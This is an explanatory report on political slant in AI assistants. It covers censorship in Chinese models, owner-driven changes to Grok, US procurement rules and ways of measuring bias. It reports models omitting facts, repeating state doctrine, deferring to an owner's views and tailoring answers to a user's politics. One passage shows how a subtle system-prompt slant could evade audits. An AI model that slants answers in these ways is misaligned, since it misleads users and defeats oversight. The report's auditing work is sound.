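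The refusal is annoying, but it gives her a reason to look elsewhere. The omission is the hardest to catch because each statement is true and the paragraph looks ready to use in an essay. Euronews (2026) describes a real case in which a Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China.

Official doctrine is sometimes easy to recognise. When Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots to compare Chinese and Western democracy, all three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, its account of the test, describes the answers as almost identical each time. But the third answer in the table also includes the claim that the crackdown brought prosperity. A student who knows little about China's economy could easily copy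 that into an essay as fact.

Counting refusals therefore misses much of the censorship, and some refusals may reflect ordinary caution about violence instead. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) controls for this caution by pairing each of 32 questions about China with a similar one about another country. The Tiananmen question, for example, is paired with one about Kent State University in Ohio, where soldiers shot four students dead in 1970. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart, which general caution cannot explain.

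### What the tests of Chinese models found

The main peer-reviewed comparison, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, covered nine models and 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, while the Western models refused at most 3% of the time. Euronews reports that inaccuracy among the Chinese models ranged from 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM to 22% for DeepSeek, and that no model from outside China exceeded 10%. So some Chinese models were about as accurate as foreign ones when they did answer. The gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't fully explain them.

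The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger benchmark on 28 September 2026. It tested six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. An automated judge sorted the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced, depending on the model. The figure was 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

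That refusal rate is unusual among current Chinese models. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages and found that most of the recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. They sometimes criticise China too. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation from the United Nations and others. Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and generally less favourable when a system prompt said they were working for a US company.

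Alibaba's Qwen has attracted attention because many companies build on it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported in October on an analysis in which Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use the model. Their customers are unlikely to ask them about the protests, but a student using a study app built on Qwen might.

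In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in its comparison. Earlier that year, the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek alters or suppresses answers on sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reproduces a post in which Taiwan's foreign ministry publicised that figure. The 85% figure combines refusals with altered answers, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be misled without noticing.

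Many of these testers have something to gain from an alarming result. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models. When LatticeFlow AI announced in September 2026 that political bias in Chinese models had grown, it also presented its own framework for measuring that bias. The US government sees China as its main rival in AI, and Taiwan's government is trying to prevent a Chinese takeover. The results still deserve some trust because they agree in direction with the peer-reviewed study. The percentages are less informative because the testers deliberately chose sensitive questions, and the figures would be far lower for a typical user's questions.

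Some models made outside China show the same slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took different positions in Chinese and English, though the Chinese models had the most severe problems. Mendès France found that Mistral Medium, a French model, answered no or denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, made by the American company Nvidia. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples that Nvidia generated with DeepSeek and Qwen. These were less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples in one stage of training, so the explanation remains a guess until someone retrains the model without them.

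### Questions about other countries

Most tests of Chinese models use questions about China, but CEIAS asked four models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of the opposition. Claude scored how much unnecessary material about China each answer contained. Kimi K2.5's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order began with Australia but soon moved on to the peaceful development of China under party leadership.

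On the ten most sensitive topics, such material replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Chinese. The rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Chinese for GLM-5 but stayed at about 14% for Qwen 3.5. Answers about culture, geography and most economic subjects were generally free of such material, except those about Taiwan. Qwen answered a question about Taiwan's national cuisine by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

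CEIAS attributes the pattern to Chinese regulation, because it varied with the topic of the question and had little to do with the country's relations with China. Training models to recognise sensitive topics could plausibly have this side effect, but the test doesn't prove it. CEIAS ran the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose hosts may add their own instructions, and asked each question only once per language. Still, a student writing about press freedom in Estonia has little reason to expect Chinese doctrine in the answer, and some of these answers would be useless for her essay even if she recognised the doctrine.

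### Official warnings and bans

Estonia's foreign intelligence service raised this concern in its 2026 report, warning that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" on Estonian security (quoted in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*). A test by the non-profit Policy Genome had more mixed results. StopFake reports that DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's talking points. The test used only seven questions.

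Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). Taiwan's ban also covers public schools. Governments have justified such bans mainly on data security grounds, because DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China. That reason doesn't apply to a copy running on a school's own computers, and banning the app doesn't remove a slant in the model's parameters.

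The French state has tried a warning label instead. In 2026, the platform it offers ministries and agencies for building AI tools included two Chinese models. The platform's description of DeepSeek V4 Flash warns that the model may censor some answers. Mendès France's *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (2026) points out that Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, had no such warning. Such a label helps the civil servants who choose a model, but the people who use the finished tool may never read it.

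### How much this matters outside China

Censorship has not stopped Chinese models from spreading. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), observers in 2023 expected censorship to hold Chinese developers back. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted about 2 billion for the year, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Even the lower figure is several times Google's 418 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since a single company's software can download the same model many times.

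This is a good reply to the prediction that censorship would ruin Chinese models commercially, but it doesn't make the slant harmless, because wide use increases the number of people it could reach. IANS gives estimates that downloads of DeepSeek's own app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, and reports that most consumers outside China prefer American assistants. A foreign student may therefore be more likely to encounter a Chinese model through another company's product, where its origin is harder to see, than through the developer's own app.

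Defenders can also point out that most uses aren't political. In the test on company reports, only 18 refusals remained among 23,736 attempts by Chinese models, or 0.08%. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Aleph Alpha found that answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced. The political rules will rarely matter for help with algebra or a chemistry report. But Ozerov found that in routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

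The remaining reply, that nobody has shown that Chinese assistants change foreign users' views, appears to be correct. The tests described here all scored answers, and none measured what readers believed afterwards. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on Chinese models by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, notes that research on how chatbots influence individual views has only just begun. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people outside China to use either a Chinese assistant or another one for everyday work and then compared their opinions of China. Without such an experiment, the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that the effect is small.

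## How American owners and the US government can shape American assistants

American developers do not need a regulator's approval for their assistants' political answers, so a company's owner has the most direct control over those answers. An owner can order a change to the system prompt or to post-training without announcing it. Grok is the best-documented case because it answers many questions in public posts on X, the social network Elon Musk also owns.

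### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt that Grok used on X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary. That reply called the claim "highly debated", which made it seem more credible than it is.

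Users quickly shared examples of Grok's replies about "white genocide". The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI took nearly two days to explain, Cheddar reports. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. It promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but did not say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Many people suspected Musk because he had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but xAI's statement named nobody.

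It was the second such incident that year. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder (2025).

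### Later changes to Grok's political answers

In July 2025 xAI itself gave Grok new instructions to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. The same day, Grok praised Hitler in several posts, and xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

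Musk also intervened over individual answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk complained and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

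To measure the overall change, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

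Musk therefore did influence Grok's answers, but imprecisely, probably because a few sentences in a prompt can't fully override what the model learned in training. The Times recreated old versions of Grok rather than collecting answers as xAI made each change, so its test is better evidence of how the prompts affect answers than of what users saw. The version for business customers was more neutral than the one on X, which suggests that a company can easily give its business and public versions different political tones.

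An owner's views can affect an assistant's answers even when nobody orders it, as happened with Grok 4, released that July. The model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contested subject. According to AiNews, the programmer Jeremy Howard could find no such instruction in the system prompt, and in one test the references to Musk disappeared when the question said "situation" instead of "conflict". Reading the published prompt alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. xAI said the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company added an instruction to "provide your own reasoned perspective", which Willison (2025) reproduces.

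### What a subtle change would look like

One screenshot was enough to expose the May change, because readers don't expect South African politics in an answer about baseball. The replies were also public, so thousands of people could compare them.

A careful operator would avoid both problems. Suppose a line in the system prompt tells an assistant to mention job losses first whenever someone asks about the minimum wage. The line would not affect answers about baseball. Students who ask about the minimum wage expect to read about jobs, and each sees only one plausible paragraph.

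An outsider would have to detect the change by counting how many summaries begin with job losses. If the share rises from 50% to 55%, a researcher needs about 1,600 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it rises to 80%, about 40 answers from each are enough. An operator who wants a large effect therefore takes a much greater risk of discovery. The researcher also has to know which subject to test and have access to the old version. The Times could recreate old versions of Grok because the old prompts were available, but most companies publish less.

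### The July 2025 order

The US government has mostly used its power as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- *Truth-seeking* means that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
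- *Ideological neutrality* means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not tilted to suit "ideological dogmas". The order's one example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. An openly conservative or progressive assistant might therefore satisfy this part of the order, although it would seem to conflict with the demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor must pay for taking the model out of service.

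### What vendors must disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which the head of the White House budget office sent to agencies that December, explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

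An agency planning a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, can ask for more, including the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing with paired prompts on political topics, which might ask for the case for a Democratic policy and then for the matching Republican one. Agencies can also ask whether the developer has changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The guidance discourages requests for the model's parameters.

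These rules cover ordinary agencies but not national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. A self-test can still be useful if the vendor publishes the questions and answers, but the guidance doesn't require that.

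### The contract clause and the Pentagon memo

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, turned the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the neutrality wording and named DEI. It also allowed the government to test a model at any time with questions it would not have to show the vendor.

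After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a milder clause at the end of September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. They must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of a model at any time. If it terminates a contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor's liability for removing the model cannot exceed 25% of the order.

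The clause took effect on 19 October as an interim policy, and a formal rulemaking will follow. It covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools that the government buys, but not AI that contractors use only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo in which John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, reminded buyers that they must comply with the order. The memo comes with three templates: a form for choosing how much a vendor must disclose, text for requests to vendors, and text for the contract. Buyers can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. The same company may therefore promise ideological neutrality to the Pentagon and only reasonable efforts at objectivity to a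 civilian agency.

### Whether the rules reach the public versions

None of these documents regulates the assistants that students use at home. The order describes the government as "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, and Vought's guidance excludes rules for use outside the agencies.

The indirect effect is harder to judge. A vendor can cheaply write a separate system prompt for federal customers, as xAI's business version suggests, but separate post-training costs more, so a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everyone. Trump clearly hoped for a wider effect, and at the signing he urged "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness.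 The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but both also had commercial reasons to reassure customers on the right and the left.

### Removing a slant or imposing one

The administration argues that it is correcting a slant that developers had built in. The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other groups. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures of the founders are a fair example of a developer's aims damaging accuracy, and Google suspended its image generator's pictures of people over such errors in 2024. But two of the three examples concern pictures, and none shows a systematic slant in summaries or essays.

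Many suppliers object that they can't deliver what the government wants. A company that builds a service on somebody else's model can't "guarantee model neutrality", according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It can document its own prompts and sample its own outputs, but it doesn't have the developer's test methods. The draft would also pass obligations on to developers of open-weight models, which the contractors' association PSC (2026) called unworkable because those developers may have no contact with the government. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These companies want fewer obligations, so they have an interest in making the task sound impossible, but they are right that nobody can guarantee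 that every answer will be neutral when the system's wording varies each time.

Lawyers, too, worry that the standard is vague. Baker Botts, a law firm, warned that under the first draft the government could treat a company's tests for racial or sexual discrimination as prohibited ideology, although some state laws increasingly require such tests. GSA's final wording partly addresses this concern. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" language (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

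Civil liberties groups object for a different reason. They fear that a government that judges neutrality can pressure speech, even if it starts by addressing a real slant. The think tank Brookings published an article questioning what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a label for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause is less open to political abuse than the drafts were, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

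The administration could reply that every buyer needs some standard, and that taxpayers should not fund a partisan chatbot. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass them. But secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking whether officials count a statement about climate change as ideology and one about tax cuts as fact. Publishing the used questions after each round of testing would solve much of this problem.

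Officials have also accused AI companies of bias during disputes about other issues. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump did not base the order on a test of Claude's political answers. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The episode is weak evidence about Claude's slant, but it gives other vendors a reason to avoid offending the president.

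### Concerns abroad

Chinese officials and state media have long described American assistants as a political danger. In February 2023 the state newspaper China Daily warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation and manipulate global narratives. Later that year, the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This argument serves the Chinese government because it helps justify keeping uncensored assistants away from its citizens. The risk can still be real for other countries, most of which have no large developer of their own.

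European institutions worry more about dependence in general than about propaganda. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 promotes European models partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or cut off access. Some officials have also objected to political content. In July 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister said the country would report Grok to the Commission after it produced insults about Polish politicians. Three months later, the Dutch data protection authority advised voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, which had been unreliable and biased in its tests. The tests included a French chatbot as well as American ones, so switching to a European chatbot would not have removed the problem.

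The US procurement rules could add to these concerns because they let an agency ask a vendor which changes it made to satisfy foreign regulators, while a school in Lyon has no similar right to learn about changes made to satisfy the US government.

### Assistants for a whole country's schools

A national agreement can give one company's assistant to nearly every pupil in a country. In December 2025, five months after Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

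Other agreements are smaller or more cautious. Estonia's AI Leap programme planned to begin with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils in autumn 2025, using an education version of ChatGPT, and to add vocational schools in 2026. Greece agreed to try ChatGPT in a limited number of secondary schools. In November 2025, Iceland and Anthropic began a trial of Claude for teachers, who can check an answer before it reaches a class.

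Under such agreements, if one system prompt serves every school, a single added line could alter essays across the country at once. The company could add that line, or a government could do so to give pupils more favorable accounts of its record. Critics of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, may reasonably worry about both. An audit would have to test the school version in Spanish, with questions about Salvadoran politics, because results for the public version on X might not apply.

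A national contract can also protect pupils. A ministry has far more bargaining power than a family and could demand notice of every change to the assistant's system prompt, access for independent researchers and the right to end the contract without penalty. It could also offer two assistants from different companies so that teachers can compare their answers.

### What each state can require by law

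The American order and the Chinese rules both contain political standards for AI, but they rest on very different legal powers. The US government is setting conditions for the AI it buys, while the Chinese government regulates what companies may offer to the public.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that the political standards cover | Those that federal agencies buy | Those that companies offer to the public in mainland China |
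| Approval of political answers before public release | Not required | Required through registration |
| Main penalty | Loss of the contract and some costs | Loss of the right to offer the service |
| Answers that criticise the government | Legal, and the constitution limits attempts to ban them | Illegal if they fall under broad bans, such as harming the national image |
| Challenge in court | Possible, and Anthropic has used it | Very unlikely to succeed against the political rules |

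The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the main reason for the difference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social networks, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the government may not correct the balance of private speech merely because it considers that speech biased. In *NRA v. Vullo*, also in 2024, the court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A 2013 ruling prevents the government from using a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. By analogy, an agency could require a neutral model for its own staff but would have trouble making the vendor change the model it offers the public.

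How far these protections apply to chatbots is less certain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output counts as speech. If higher courts rule that it does not, Congress would have more freedom to regulate political answers directly.

Officials can also apply pressure without issuing a rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A company may change an answer to avoid such an investigation, or to protect a contract or an export licence, and a court won't review the change unless someone challenges it. This pressure is much weaker than China's system, which can keep an assistant off the market, but the public is less likely to find out about it.

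The First Amendment restrains the government, not the owners of AI companies. If a chatbot's answers count as its company's speech, the amendment would stop Congress from ordering Grok to praise the president, but it would probably also protect Musk's right to make Grok do so.

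## How much political slant assistants show, and how it is measured

Owners and governments may be able to slant an assistant, but researchers can only tell whether it is slanted from its answers. In most tests, assistants lean left on American political questions. The size of the lean varies widely between tests, and the same model can look strongly partisan in one and nearly balanced in another.

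### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a chatbot a quiz written for people. The model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the tester converts its choices into a political position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with quizzes such as the Political Compass, which places people on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had changed little in response to the political shift in Washington. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a later study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

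Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but few students ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A forced choice also prevents many assistants from giving their normal answer, an account of both sides. Results also depend on which quiz is used. In another study that Timoneda cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Perhaps a broad statement about fairness is easier to agree with than a specific law that has drawbacks.

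A model's political score is easier to interpret when compared with the views of real people. The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch made this comparison in March 2026 using tens of thousands of survey responses. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. An assistant with a centre-left slant would therefore push most users left but a far-left user towards the centre.

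### Short answers to policy questions

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions, requesting answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed, for example, abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy.

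The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3, 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as conservative. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that matched Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but one answer is weak evidence of that.

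OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude under such a tight word limit. The limit probably does exaggerate the slant, since a second argument is the easiest thing to cut, but it can't explain everything, because Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers. The Post asked each question five times and got fairly stable results, but with so few questions, a single answer changes a model's score by three or four percentage points.

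### Paired prompts

Paired prompts test whether an assistant helps both sides equally well. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. A grader, usually another model, compares the replies. The pair fails if one reply is three full paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points.

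In the simplest version, the score is the share of pairs that pass. The table shows invented results for one model. Two testers each use 100 pairs but choose different mixes of subjects.

| Subject | Pass rate | Tester A: pairs passed | Tester B: pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and healthcare | 95% | 57 of 60 | 19 of 20 |
| Immigration | 80% | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Election fraud | 40% | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
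| Total | | 85 of 100 | 63 of 100 |

The model behaves identically in both tests but scores 85% with tester A and 63% with tester B. Neither score shows which side received worse help. Tester A's 15 failures might all favour Democrats, or they might be split almost evenly. A model could also pass every pair by giving both sides the same two weak sentences. Some of the failures on election fraud may be appropriate, if the model argued less well for a claim that the evidence contradicts.

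Anthropic published scores from a test of this kind in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66% (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's later scores were 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises* (TokenFeed, April 2026). Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the grader, but two competitors' models scored higher than Claude in 2025, so there is little sign that the company rigged it.

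The choice of grader still matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI measures slant by varying the wording of the question. It wrote about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults, including unequal coverage, personal political opinions and unjustified refusals. Particle News' *OpenAI says GPT-5 cuts political bias by 30% in internal tests* reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3, and that strongly worded liberal prompts affected the answers most.

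OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and algebra. If, for example, one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The Post's figure for a later model was far higher, at 80%, but the Post asked only contested questions and counted any answer that gave just one side. OpenAI used its own definition of bias and, as The Decoder reports, developed the test mainly for English and the United States.

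### Ratings by voters

In all these tests, a company, a journalist or another model decides what counts as slanted. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford instead asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. According to Schaul, respondents preferred neutral answers even over those that matched their own party's views. The Post took its questions from this study, which tested older models.

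Voters' ratings are better at detecting slanted wording than missing information. Voters may notice a sneering tone or a loaded word that an automatic grader misses. But if a summary of a strike leaves out the workers' main grievance, readers who don't know about it may rate the summary as perfectly fair, whichever party they support.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

In the Netherlands, many voters use websites that compare their opinions with party programmes. Before the election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two of these sites. Euronews reports that the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. A reliable adviser should therefore have recommended each party about equally often.

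When asked for voting advice, chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a voter's profile matched them perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

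A test that only averaged left and right would have missed most of this bias, because the two favoured parties nearly cancel each other out. *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports that the watchdog did not consider the bias deliberate and blamed the way chatbots work.

Danish researchers reached a similar conclusion after asking several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral, to take positions on statements from the questionnaires that Danish candidates answer before elections (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They advised against using chatbots for political advice.

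Some audits combine slant with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. An unbiased answer with a wrong date counts as a failure, so the 90% figure can't be used to measure slant.

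### Answers that depend on the user

Most of these tests use prompts that include nothing about the person asking, but real users often reveal something about themselves, and assistants can adjust to it. Early evidence came from the 2024 US presidential election, when a team at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that many answers shifted when the prompt included a statement such as "I am a Democrat". Answers also changed over time. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated her more with "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". Those models are now old, but the study shows why results from a single day can become outdated within weeks.

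Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested this adjustment in July 2026 with 7,500 scripted conversations. Timoneda randomly assigned each scripted user a political identity, which the user revealed by chatting about a topic. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Everything else in the script was the same. Two models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer that described both sides without taking a position as a refusal.

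| Model | Refused to take a position on abortion | Positions it took |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Average of 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average, and mostly for strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | About 4 for strong liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Liberal for most users but 0.1 for strong conservatives |
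| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Averages between 6.7 and 8.4, depending on the group |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

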